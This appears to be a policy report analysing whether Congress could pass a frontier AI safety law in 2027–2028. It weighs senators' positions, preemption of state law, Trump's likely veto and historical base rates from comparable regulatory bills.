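Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, may determine how many Democrats would accept preemption of state laws. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, cites her opposition as one reason that broad preemption is unlikely. Roll Call describes her opposition as conditional on the federal standard being too weak. If Roll Call is right, she and Cruz could still agree on strong federal duties that displace only state rules on the same subjects.

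Finding more Republicans will be harder because some of the more flexible ones are leaving. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim that AI danger is a "hoax" and wanted companies to design their own rules first and Congress to "codify some of them." He retires in January, when Democrat Roy Cooper takes his seat. The count above leaves out Marsha Blackburn, who drafted a duty of care but ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026.

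### Why authority to halt has less support

Of the four, only Thune and Cruz have negotiated over a government power to block a model. Neither Hawley's bill nor Kennedy's includes such a power. Hawley and Kennedy might vote for more than their own bills contain, but neither has committed to doing so.

Cruz's demand for judges suggests one way to win enough Republican support. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model first and defend the decision in court later. A bill could instead require the government to persuade a judge before suspending a model, with a faster hearing in emergencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for this order and would put the burden of proof on the government. Such a law would still meet this report's definition of authority to halt, because the court order would be based on the model's danger.

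Cato's reason for wanting judges may also appeal to Democrats, so a shutdown power could lose votes in both parties. Cato argues that the White House has already used its informal power over AI companies arbitrarily, citing the treatment of Anthropic, and would do the same with a shutdown power. Any such power enacted before 2029 would go first to Trump's appointees. Democrats plan to spend 2027 investigating whether political pressure shaped the Commerce Department's chip export decisions, so some will hesitate to let the same department shut down a company's main product.

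### House Republicans and the new caucus

House Democrats can pass a bill alone, so Republican votes in the House matter mainly for overriding a veto, which would take 28 to 30 of them. Far fewer House Republicans are known to support binding rules. Jay Obernolte and two Republican colleagues sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas sponsored the Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu.

Other Republicans have taken smaller steps. Mike Lawler of New York and Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which directs a federal standards agency to write standards and guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, though guidelines alone would not bind developers. Russell Fry of South Carolina is co-founding a caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus wants to start work on a federal framework, but its members may care more about keeping costs down than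 about catastrophic risk.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started in November, is closer to the subject. Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia chair it with Moran, and Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined. Even if half were Republicans, that would be less than half the number needed for an override. A caucus also cannot hold markups or send bills to the floor. This one may be most useful after the next serious incident, because its members plan to assess what went wrong and report to Congress quickly.

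Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker, said of AI companies in September, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He will lose control of the House schedule in January, but many of his Republican colleagues probably share his view.

### What voters want

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) apparently cites the same poll and gives the wording as a "crucial or major factor" in the vote for Congress.

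That is a large number for a subject few candidates used to mention, but it is weak evidence of concern about frontier safety because the question combined AI with data centers. A voter angry about electricity bills would count the same as one worried about biological weapons. WilmerHale lists job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI issues on which candidates of both parties campaigned. Congress could respond to all three without putting any safety duty on frontier developers.

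Polls on AI safety show broad support, although their wording often makes it easy to say yes. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the Kill Switch Act, says 81% of voters in its pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would say they oppose safety, and the question doesn't mention any drawbacks.

In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults in a study sponsored with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technological competition with China. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88% chose to keep the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. Including data security probably raised both figures, but a nine-point gap between the parties is small by current standards.

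A Republican senator has more to fear from a primary than from the general public, but one recent primary suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. In June, Fiefia, who had openly defied the White House on AI, beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state primary in Utah depends on many local matters, so this is weak evidence about a U.S. Senate race.

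### Election money and what companies ask for

AI companies and their investors have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes a patchwork of state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates in both parties who favor AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state races.

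The side that wants lighter rules started with about five times as much money as Anthropic gave, but a Republican who votes for a disclosure law no longer faces industry money without help. The spending also did not keep safety advocates out of Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law as a state senator, won a House seat in November, but the year was so good for Democrats that his victory is weak evidence of how much the money matters.

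Companies differ over how much law they want. Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a discussion draft that uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act. Cato reports that the draft would override state rules only on issues it regulates. That is much narrower than the preemption that trade groups have sought, and close to the deal that Cantwell and Cruz might reach.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, have also agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. This commitment is voluntary, but it should make a legal audit requirement cheaper for both firms to meet, since they would already be doing much of the work. A law would also impose the expense on competitors that had promised less.

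Shutdown powers have less support, even among people who accept regulation. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said policymakers should concentrate on mandatory monitoring instead. But the Leadership Now Project, a group of business executives, called in November for mandatory incident reports and for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Industry support for a bill might not persuade Trump to sign it, because he thinks AI executives misjudge their own interests. In a September post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy."

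### Trump's record on AI rules

Trump has spent most of his second term trying to stop states from regulating AI. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Cruz stood beside him at the signing.

In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) found that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, although with narrower bills than in earlier years. Some of those bills covered what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so if Trump wants the state rules gone, he needs Congress. Congress therefore still has something valuable to trade with him.

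In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked it to displace state laws on AI development and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Warner's AI Safety Board would directly contradict that advice. A bill that gave the board's duties to an existing part of the Commerce Department would face less resistance.

The fight over Fiefia's bill, HB 286, shows that the White House would oppose even mild rules. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House sent its letter.

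The letter can be read as objecting to the duties themselves, which closely resemble the milder parts of the federal bills, or to a state imposing them. On the first reading, Trump would presumably veto a federal law that contained these duties. On the second, he might accept them from Congress, particularly in exchange for limits on state law. The December order and March framework are mostly about states, which supports the second reading.

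President Trump's remarks in September suggest that he considers a new statute unnecessary. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." McQue reports in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Trump told a White House event with technology executives he wanted to keep the American lead over China.

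On September 29, President Trump and a group of AI executives signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The accord also says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This wording commits no one to legislation, but a sponsor could cite it in 2027 to present a disclosure bill as the next step in the president's own plan.

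### Would he sign one?

Before the midterms, Trump promised to be "Mr. Veto" but also said there would probably be deals. Afterward, he told reporters that Democrats would keep sending him bills and he would keep vetoing them for the two years and one month he had left. MyPortal, a Greek news site, reports that he also predicted the threat of vetoes would push Democrats toward more moderate policies. He seems to expect to bargain, though possibly on terms no Democrat would accept.

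Trump has already made one such bargain. On December 3, he signed an overhaul of federal permitting for energy and infrastructure projects and praised its Democratic sponsors by name. He said "maybe the word bipartisan is the most important thing" about it, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law requires new data centers to have a plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power supply.

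So Trump will put a legal duty on the AI industry if the same bill gives him something he wants. This law gave him faster construction, limits on environmental lawsuits and an answer to complaints about electricity prices. The Associated Press calls it one of the rare times he chose to work with Democrats. A frontier AI bill would need to offer him something comparable, most obviously relief from state laws.

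Trump has other reasons to sign a disclosure law. His party has just lost an election in which AI was a major issue, and his own Commerce Department would write the first rules. If Thune and Cruz had negotiated the bill, signing it would not look like giving in to Democrats. Bernie Sanders, who wants much stricter limits, thinks Trump may be persuadable on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day."

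The same habit makes any promise from Trump unreliable, and there are good reasons to expect a veto. He cannot run again, so public opinion puts less pressure on him than on members of Congress. To sign a safety law, he would also have to accept publicly that a danger he called a hoax deserves regulation. He may prefer informal power over the companies to a statute that tells him when and how to use it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would remove some of that power.

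The content of the Democratic bill will affect whether Trump signs it. Cato argues that narrow bills are the most likely to become law under a president who prefers light regulation. But Chuck Schumer's office promises "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers. Each added subject gives Trump and Senate Republicans another reason to reject the bill, so Democrats may have to separate the frontier safety provisions from the rest to get his signature.

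Democrats could also decide to wait for a friendlier president. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, argued against waiting when he wrote to both candidates for Senate leader that the party has "a two-year audition" to show it can deliver on AI safety, among other things. Enacting laws would help show that, but Democrats could also campaign on vetoed bills, and some may prefer that to a weak compromise.

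A serious accident could make Republicans and Trump more willing to accept a statute. Solender notes that the large bipartisan laws of 2021 and 2022, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But Democrats held the White House and both chambers then, so those laws are an uncertain guide to the effect of a crisis under Trump. The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from AI company employees in September produced new bills and caucuses but no statute. Passing one would probably take an event with visible victims and a clear link to a frontier model. The outages that disrupted air travel and banking in November had no such link, and federal officials concluded they were not a cyberattack.

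### The defense bill as a live test

If Trump would veto a standalone frontier bill, Congress could attach it to one he wants. The annual defense authorization is the usual choice, and the fiscal 2027 bill is now a test of whether that works for AI. Lawmakers of both parties want to add limits on chip sales to China. These limits would restrict the AI industry in ways the administration has resisted, though they would not count as a frontier AI statute.

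*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a July move to add three export control measures to the bill.

Four main proposals were in play by early December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some export licenses. Its updated text would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where advanced processors go.
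- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' rental of computing power abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Thune called new limits highly probable. Even Nvidia has signaled that it is open to some government limits. On December 3, Congress was still deciding which measures to include. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass as high as 65%.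 He supports the measures, so his estimate may be optimistic.

Congress may have more leverage over Trump in the spending bills than in the defense authorization bill. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign "almost anything" in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. That overstates the bill's role, because it only sets defense policy and approves spending levels. Separate appropriations bills provide the money. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* quotes him insisting on the full amount as a December 11 shutdown deadline approached. He also vetoed a defense authorization in 2020, even though the bill was considered "must-pass."

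The more common danger is that negotiators drop a provision before the president has to decide on it, as happened with last year's bill. The GAIN AI Act, which the White House opposed, would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Negotiators cut it from the final text in late 2025, after Huang met with Trump. They also left out the ban on state AI rules that Trump wanted, because either measure might have delayed a bill they needed to finish.

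A frontier safety provision would have the same problem. By custom, negotiators avoid adding a measure from another committee's jurisdiction unless that committee's senior members from both parties agree. Cantwell could approve an AI provision as chair, but the senior Republican could still object. If that were Cruz, he would have less formal power than he has now but could keep a short provision out of a defense bill almost as easily.

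The chip limits have a national scandal and the leaders of both parties behind them, so their failure this month would be a bad sign for frontier rules. Their passage would be less informative, because Johnson supports chip limits but opposes safety rules, and many Republicans think safety rules, unlike chip limits, would help China win. Democrats will have two more chances to legislate this way, in the defense bills for fiscal 2028 and 2029, which Congress should finish in late 2027 and late 2028.

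### When large majorities prevailed

Trump has given way to Congress, or lost to it, when nearly everyone in both parties opposed his position. The table shows three prominent cases.

| Measure | House | Senate | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia sanctions law, 2017 | 419–3 | 98–2 | Signed it, calling it "seriously flawed" |
| Defense authorization, December 2020 to January 2021 | 335–78, then 322–87 to override | 84–13, then 81–13 to override | Vetoed it and lost |
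| Epstein files law, 2025 | 427–1 | Unanimous consent | Opposed it for months, then signed it |

The 2017 law limited President Trump's power to lift sanctions on Russia without giving Congress a chance to object. He disliked that restriction, but Congress was certain to override a veto, so vetoing the bill would only have added a public defeat.

The fight over the Epstein files, the Justice Department's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, followed a similar course. Four House Republicans joined Democrats in a petition that forced a vote on a bill to release them. Trump and Johnson had resisted, but once the petition succeeded and many more Republicans were ready to vote yes, Trump told Republicans to support the bill. The House passed it almost unanimously two days later, because few members wanted to explain a vote against releasing the files. A recorded vote on AI incident reports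 might create some of the same pressure, but members can more easily defend a no vote on a technical bill that industry groups dislike.

Trump vetoed only one of the three bills, the 2020 defense bill, and the votes on it give a rough measure of how many Republicans a veto can sway. About 140 House Republicans voted for the bill in December, and 109 voted to override the veto, 22% fewer. If an AI bill lost supporters at the same rate, it would need 36 to 39 House Republicans at first passage to keep the 28 to 30 required for an override.

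Three of the four senators counted above would be doubtful votes to override a veto. Hawley, Kennedy and Cruz all voted to sustain the 2020 veto. They had also opposed the bill itself, so their votes don't prove that they would abandon a measure they had written, but they make it unwise to count a Republican sponsor as an override vote.

These three cases also exclude the times when bipartisan majorities lost. In March 2019, 12 Republican senators voted to end Trump's declaration of an emergency at the southern border, one more than an AI override would need today if every Democrat voted yes. Trump vetoed the measure, and the House fell 38 votes short of an override, with only 14 Republicans in favor. No frontier AI bill has yet had that much Republican support.

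The situation most like January 2021 would come in December 2028. Trump would again be weeks from leaving office, his successor would already be elected, and Congress would be finishing a defense bill. Republicans would have less to fear from crossing him, but Democrats would have to send him the bill early enough to leave time for an override.

A law passed over Trump's objections would still depend on his administration to enforce it. After Trump signed the Russia sanctions law, his administration was slow to impose some of the penalties it required, and the Justice Department missed the deadline for releasing all of the Epstein files. The administration could easily delay the FRONTIER Act's outside verification duty in the same way. Sponsors who expect a reluctant president could have the duty start on a fixed date, but that change might lose them a Republican vote.

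## How have comparable laws passed or failed?

Six of the eleven serious federal attempts since 2002 to regulate a technology or an industry's risks became law. Three of the laws and three of the failures came under divided government. But the 55% success rate is too high a starting estimate for a frontier AI bill, because it leaves out bills that died early and counts a law that took three Congresses to pass the same as one that took five months.

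### The selection rule

Each of the eleven bills below had at least one version that would have put enforceable duties on private companies to control the risks of a technology or an industry. Each also won approval from at least a subcommittee, and was either enacted between 2002 and 2025 or had its last serious push in a Congress that ended in that period. The eleven are only a sample of the bills that meet these criteria, and they lean toward finance and technology.

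Party control comes from the U.S. Senate's list of its party divisions and from the House seat counts in Brookings (2024). The Sarbanes–Oxley Act counts as passing under divided government only because Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001, which gave Democrats control of the Senate by one seat. The years run from the first bill in each effort to the outcome. Choosing that first bill takes some judgment, since most of these proposals grew out of earlier ones.

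| Measure | Party control at the outcome | Years | Last votes | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | Divided: Republican president and House, Democratic Senate | 0.5 | House 423–3, Senate 99–0 | Own bill |
| Chemical safety reform, 2016 | Divided: Democratic president, Republican Congress | 5.2 | House 403–12, Senate voice vote | Own bill |
| TikTok divestiture law, 2024 | Divided: Democratic president and Senate, Republican House | 1.4 | House 360–58, Senate 79–18 | Foreign aid package |
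| Dodd–Frank Act, 2010 | Unified Democratic | 1.0 | House 237–192, Senate 60–39 | Own bill |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Unified Republican | 0.9 | House 409–2, Senate unanimous consent | Own bill |
| GENIUS Act, 2025 | Unified Republican | 3.1 | House 308–122, Senate 68–30 | Own bill |
| Climate bill, failed 2010 | Unified Democratic | 7.5 | House 219–212, no Senate vote | Own bill |
| Cybersecurity bill, failed 2012 | Divided: Democratic president and Senate, Republican House | 3.6 | Senate cloture failed, 51–47 | Own bill |
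| Privacy bill, failed 2022 | Unified Democratic | 3.1 | House committee 53–2 | Own bill |
| Privacy bill, failed 2024 | Divided: Democratic president and Senate, Republican House | 5.1 | House subcommittee voice vote | Own bill |
| Kids Online Safety Act, failed 2024 | Divided: Democratic president and Senate, Republican House | 2.9 | Senate 91–3, no House vote | Joined to a children's privacy bill |

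### Laws that followed a crisis or a security alarm

Sarbanes–Oxley set up a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and required executives to certify their companies' accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, the House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. The accounting profession was resisting a stricter Senate version when the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. In July, both chambers approved a text close to the Senate's. The stock market was falling, and the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that lawmakers feared the political fallout. Opponents still kept out a requirement that companies count stock options as an expense.

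Dodd–Frank, the response to the 2008 financial crisis, put new duties on banks and created a consumer protection agency. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress but still needed three Republican senators to pass it. One of them, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, objected to a $19 billion charge on large financial firms, and negotiators removed it. Sponsors of a frontier AI bill should expect similar demands from the last senators they need to pass it, even in 2029.

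The TikTok law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The House passed a first version in March 2024, eight days after its introduction, with 50 Democrats and 15 Republicans opposed (Communications Daily, *House Approves TikTok Divestment Bill With Bipartisan 352-65 Vote*, 2024). The Senate was slow to take it up. House leaders then revised the bill to give ByteDance up to a year to sell and attached it to an aid package for Ukraine and Israel, which became law on April 24.

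The TikTok case shows that a divided Congress can order a popular product off the market, but that such an order can have little effect if the president won't enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and three days later Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days, according to Tech Policy Press. He later extended the suspension several times.

### Laws that companies were willing to accept

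The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI, within 48 hours of a victim's request. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who are also negotiating the Senate's frontier AI draft, introduced it in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House ran out of time. It became law the following May, with support from major platforms and Melania Trump. The duty is narrow, and almost no politician would want to defend the conduct it addresses.

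The GENIUS Act regulates issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every token with safe assets and publish their reserves monthly. The industry wanted the law because federal approval would make its product more respectable. Democrats blocked the bill on the first Senate cloture vote in May 2025, then 18 of them voted for a revised version in June. Among the laws compared here, it is the best example of Trump signing rules for a new technology that a large minority of Democrats also supported. However, it gave the industry a business benefit that frontier AI safety duties would not obviously provide.

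### The chemicals bargain of 2016

The chemical safety reform is the closest precedent for trading federal duties for limits on state law. It rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over dangerous chemicals but made that power hard to use. The EPA could order tests on a chemical only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without tests. In 1991, a federal appeals court overturned the agency's asbestos ban, partly because of how the court interpreted the act's requirement to weigh costs.

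More than 30 states filled the gap with restrictions on substances such as lead, mercury and flame retardants, according to the law firm K&L Gates. In its *2016 Amendments to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, complained of a confusing "patchwork" and of pressure on companies to drop certain products. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that supported the reform, said lost consumer confidence had led many businesses to support a national system "even if that means tougher regulation."

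Chemicals policy reform took three Congresses. The first bill listed in EDF's *Legislative history of chemicals policy reform* is one that Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced in April 2011. A Senate committee approved a version in 2012, but it never reached a floor vote. Lautenberg then negotiated a compromise with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, and they introduced it in May 2013. Lautenberg died less than two weeks later, and Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over his work on the bill.

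After Republicans won the Senate in 2014, many people thought a strong environmental law was impossible and urged the sponsors to wait, Udall later recalled in the Congressional Record's *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015* (2016). Some Democrats may also advise waiting on AI legislation in 2027. Udall and Vitter went ahead and introduced a new bill in March 2015, and about a dozen major changes in committee won over more Democrats. By the time they sought a floor vote, they had 60 cosponsors, enough to end a filibuster. The Senate passed the bill that December without a recorded vote.

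The House passed the bill 403 to 12 in its final vote in May 2016, with three Republicans and nine Democrats opposed, as ProPublica's *House Vote 238* shows. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky briefly delayed the bill with a hold, the National Law Review reported. The Senate then approved it by voice vote, and Obama signed it on June 22.

The EPA gained substantial power. Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 114-182* (2016) lists the main changes:

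- The agency can order tests more easily and must review new chemicals, which it previously could choose not to do.
- It must judge whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs.
- If it finds such a risk, it must regulate the chemical until the risk is gone, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule.

Companies also cannot start making a new chemical for sale until the EPA has made a finding about its risks. This requirement is stronger than anything in the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer release a model without prior approval.

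In exchange, companies got limits on state law that take effect one chemical at a time, as the EPA acts.

| Stage of the EPA's work | Can a state impose a new restriction? |
|---|---|
| The EPA has not begun to review the chemical | Yes |
| The EPA is deciding whether the chemical is a high priority | Yes, and a state that acts in this window, which lasts up to 18 months, can keep its rule during the evaluation |
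| The EPA is evaluating a high-priority chemical | Generally no, unless the EPA grants a waiver |
| The EPA has found no unreasonable risk or has issued a final rule | Generally no, unless the EPA grants a waiver |

States also kept every restriction they had adopted before April 22, 2016, and could still take new action under older state laws, such as California's Proposition 65. The first ten chemicals the EPA evaluated were exempt from the pause on state action. People could still sue companies under state law.

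Barbara Boxer of California, the committee's top Democrat, had wanted federal minimum standards that states could exceed. She accepted the compromise because "if a bad EPA takes no action, States will be free to act." Ed Markey of Massachusetts said many Democrats agreed to preemption only as they secured a stronger federal program. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York still voted no because a state might have to wait years while the EPA studied a chemical. The final supporters included the EPA, the chemical industry, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and trial lawyers. The National Governors Association's *State Groups Applaud TSCA Reform Act* praised the effort on behalf of three state organizations.

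Congress could use the same timing in a frontier AI law by leaving state audit rules in force until the Commerce Department had licensed outside verifiers and companies had hired them. If the department licensed no one, the state rules would remain in force, and companies would have a reason to press it to act. The July FRONTIER Act limits state law without such a condition.

The precedent has weaknesses. Obama wanted stronger regulation, and the chemical industry could help persuade the reluctant Republicans who controlled Congress. In 2027, the reluctant party will hold the presidency, and Trump has dismissed industry calls for regulation. Chemical companies also faced restrictions in more than 30 states. Only a few states have laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, so AI companies have less reason to make the same trade.

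### Bills that failed inside Congress

The 2009–10 climate bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold tradable permits. It passed the House in June 2009 with eight Republican votes, while 44 Democrats opposed it. The president supported the bill, and Democrats controlled both chambers, holding 60 Senate seats with their allies for several months. But Democratic senators from states that depended on coal and heavy industry had doubts, and this split in the party led Majority Leader Harry Reid to give up in July 2010 without a vote on the bill.

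The main purpose of the 2012 cybersecurity bill was originally to let the Department of Homeland Security set mandatory standards for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The sponsors made the standards voluntary after the Chamber of Commerce and many Republicans objected, but the bill still fell short of 60 votes in the Senate in August and again in November.

One duty from that debate became law ten years later. In March 2022, Congress used a government spending bill to require critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. Negotiators had left the same idea out of the defense authorization three months earlier. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 72-hour deadline, and Congress could also pass its reporting rules as part of a larger bill if the rest of the act stalls.

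The privacy bills failed largely over state law. In July 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill to set national limits on how companies collect and use personal data. It would have overridden most comparable state laws and let people sue over some violations. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California said the bill did not guarantee all the protections in her state's law, and she never scheduled a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

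In April 2024, Cantwell published a compromise privacy bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. It would also have displaced most state privacy laws but given people broader rights to sue. House Republican leaders disliked it, and civil rights groups objected when negotiators removed protections against discriminatory uses of data. In June, McMorris Rodgers canceled the committee vote just before it was due to begin.

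The two bills are evidence that Cantwell's opposition to preempting AI laws also depends on how strong the federal duties are. They show that a 53–2 House committee vote would not be enough to win her over.

The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Microsoft, Snap and X supported it, while a trade group representing Meta and Google opposed it. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024. House Republican leaders worried about its effect on speech, and a House committee approved a different version that never reached the floor. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft on frontier AI also relies on a duty of care and could draw the same complaint that the duty is too vague.

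### The base rate

Six of the eleven attempts became law, a base rate of 55%. Three of the six that ended under divided government passed (50%), as did three of the five that ended under unified government (60%). One different outcome could reverse the order of the last two rates, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of party control.

The choice of cases matters just as much. The TikTok law could come out because it targeted one foreign-owned app, and the GENIUS Act because it gave an industry rules it had asked for. Several other bills could come in:

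- The House passed a self-driving car bill in 2017 that combined federal safety reports with limits on state rules. The industry supported it and Republicans controlled the government, but Democratic senators blocked the Senate version.
- After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, a Senate committee approved a rail safety bill. It never got a floor vote in the divided Congress of 2023–2024.
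- In August 2008, George W. Bush signed a law requiring outside safety tests for children's products, which a Democratic Congress had passed after large recalls of toys with lead paint.
- In December 2020, Trump signed new safety duties for aircraft manufacturers. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, and Congress had put the provisions in a large spending bill.

| Set of cases | All cases | Cases that ended under divided government |
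|---|---|---|
| The original eleven | 6 of 11 (55%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Remove TikTok | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Remove TikTok and GENIUS | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Add self-driving cars and rail safety | 6 of 13 (46%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Add children's products and aircraft safety | 8 of 13 (62%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Changing one or two cases can put the overall rate anywhere from 44% to 62%, and the rate under divided government anywhere from 40% to 63%. Estimates within each range are about equally defensible.

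A larger problem is that the rate measures whether an effort eventually succeeded, while the forecast for 2027–2028 covers one Congress. The two privacy bills belong to a single effort, so the set contains ten efforts. If each two-year Congress in which an effort had a bill pending counts as one attempt, there were 23 attempts. Six of them (26%) produced a law. Three of 12 attempts succeeded under divided government (25%) and three of 11 under unified government (27%).

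This rate also depends on the starting dates. The National Association of Manufacturers said Congress had worked on the chemicals law for "nearly a decade," according to Water Online's *For Manufacturers, Passage Of TSCA Reform Legislation Increases Transparency, Certainty And Safety* (2016). Counting that effort from 2005 would add three unsuccessful Congresses and lower the overall rate to 23%.

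If the current frontier AI effort began with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in September 2025, the 120th Congress will be its second. Eight of the ten past efforts entered their second Congress without a law. Two of those eight (also 25%), on TikTok and intimate images, produced a law during that Congress.

Even this lower rate probably overstates a frontier AI bill's chances, because failed bills are easier to miss than laws, whose names courts, companies and journalists keep using. In 2009, for example, Democrats introduced a bill to make energy companies disclose the chemicals they pump underground to extract gas. It is a fair comparison because it was a disclosure bill that faced industry opposition under a Democratic president and Congress, but it is not counted here because no committee voted on it. If the set contains only half of the comparable failures, the true number is ten and the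 success rate per bill falls from 55% to 38% (6 of 16). If it contains a third, the rate is 29% (6 of 21).

People also forget modest duties passed inside spending bills, such as the 2022 requirement to report cyber incidents, so the set is missing some successes. But Congress introduces thousands of bills every term and enacts a few hundred at most, so far more failures than successes could have been forgotten. No frontier AI bill had cleared a committee by early December 2026, so none yet meets the requirement for inclusion in the set.

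### Bush's last two years

In January, a Republican president will face a fully Democratic Congress, a combination that none of the eleven cases had. It last occurred in 2007–2008, when George W. Bush was also in his last two years. Four bills from that Congress show the range of outcomes.

| Bill | What happened in 2007–2008 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Drug safety duties | Passed with the renewal of fees that fund drug reviews | Already law |
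| Children's product testing | House 424–1, Senate 89–3, signed by Bush | Already law |
| Federal regulation of tobacco | House 326–102, veto threat, no Senate vote | Law in June 2009 |
| Cap on greenhouse gases | Senate cloture failed, 48–36 | Failed again in 2010 |

Both laws responded to visible victims or a deadline, and Bush was willing to sign them. Similar conditions would help a disclosure bill more than a bill that grants authority to order a halt.

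The tobacco bill is the most useful example for the period after 2028. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported it, and the House passed it by a veto-proof margin, but the Senate did not. Democrats reintroduced it in 2009 with a Democratic president and larger majorities, and Barack Obama signed it five months after taking office. A frontier AI bill that passed one chamber in 2028 could likewise start 2029 with most of the drafting and bargaining finished, though the greenhouse gas bill had that advantage too and failed.

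### What the successful bills had in common

The cybersecurity, privacy and children's safety bills all had Republican and Democratic sponsors, yet some passed and others failed. The table compares features that better distinguish the successes from the failures, starting with industry's position and state law.

| Measure | Position of the regulated industry | Treatment of state law |
|---|---|---|
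| Sarbanes–Oxley | Accountants resisted | Left states to license accountants |
| Chemical safety reform | In favor | Limited new state rules as the EPA acted |
| TikTok law | TikTok opposed | No general override |
| Dodd–Frank | Banks opposed major parts | Kept stricter state consumer protections |
| TAKE IT DOWN | Major platforms in favor | No express override |
| GENIUS | In favor | Let smaller issuers choose state supervision that met federal standards |
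| Climate bill | Split | Suspended state permit-trading programs for six years |
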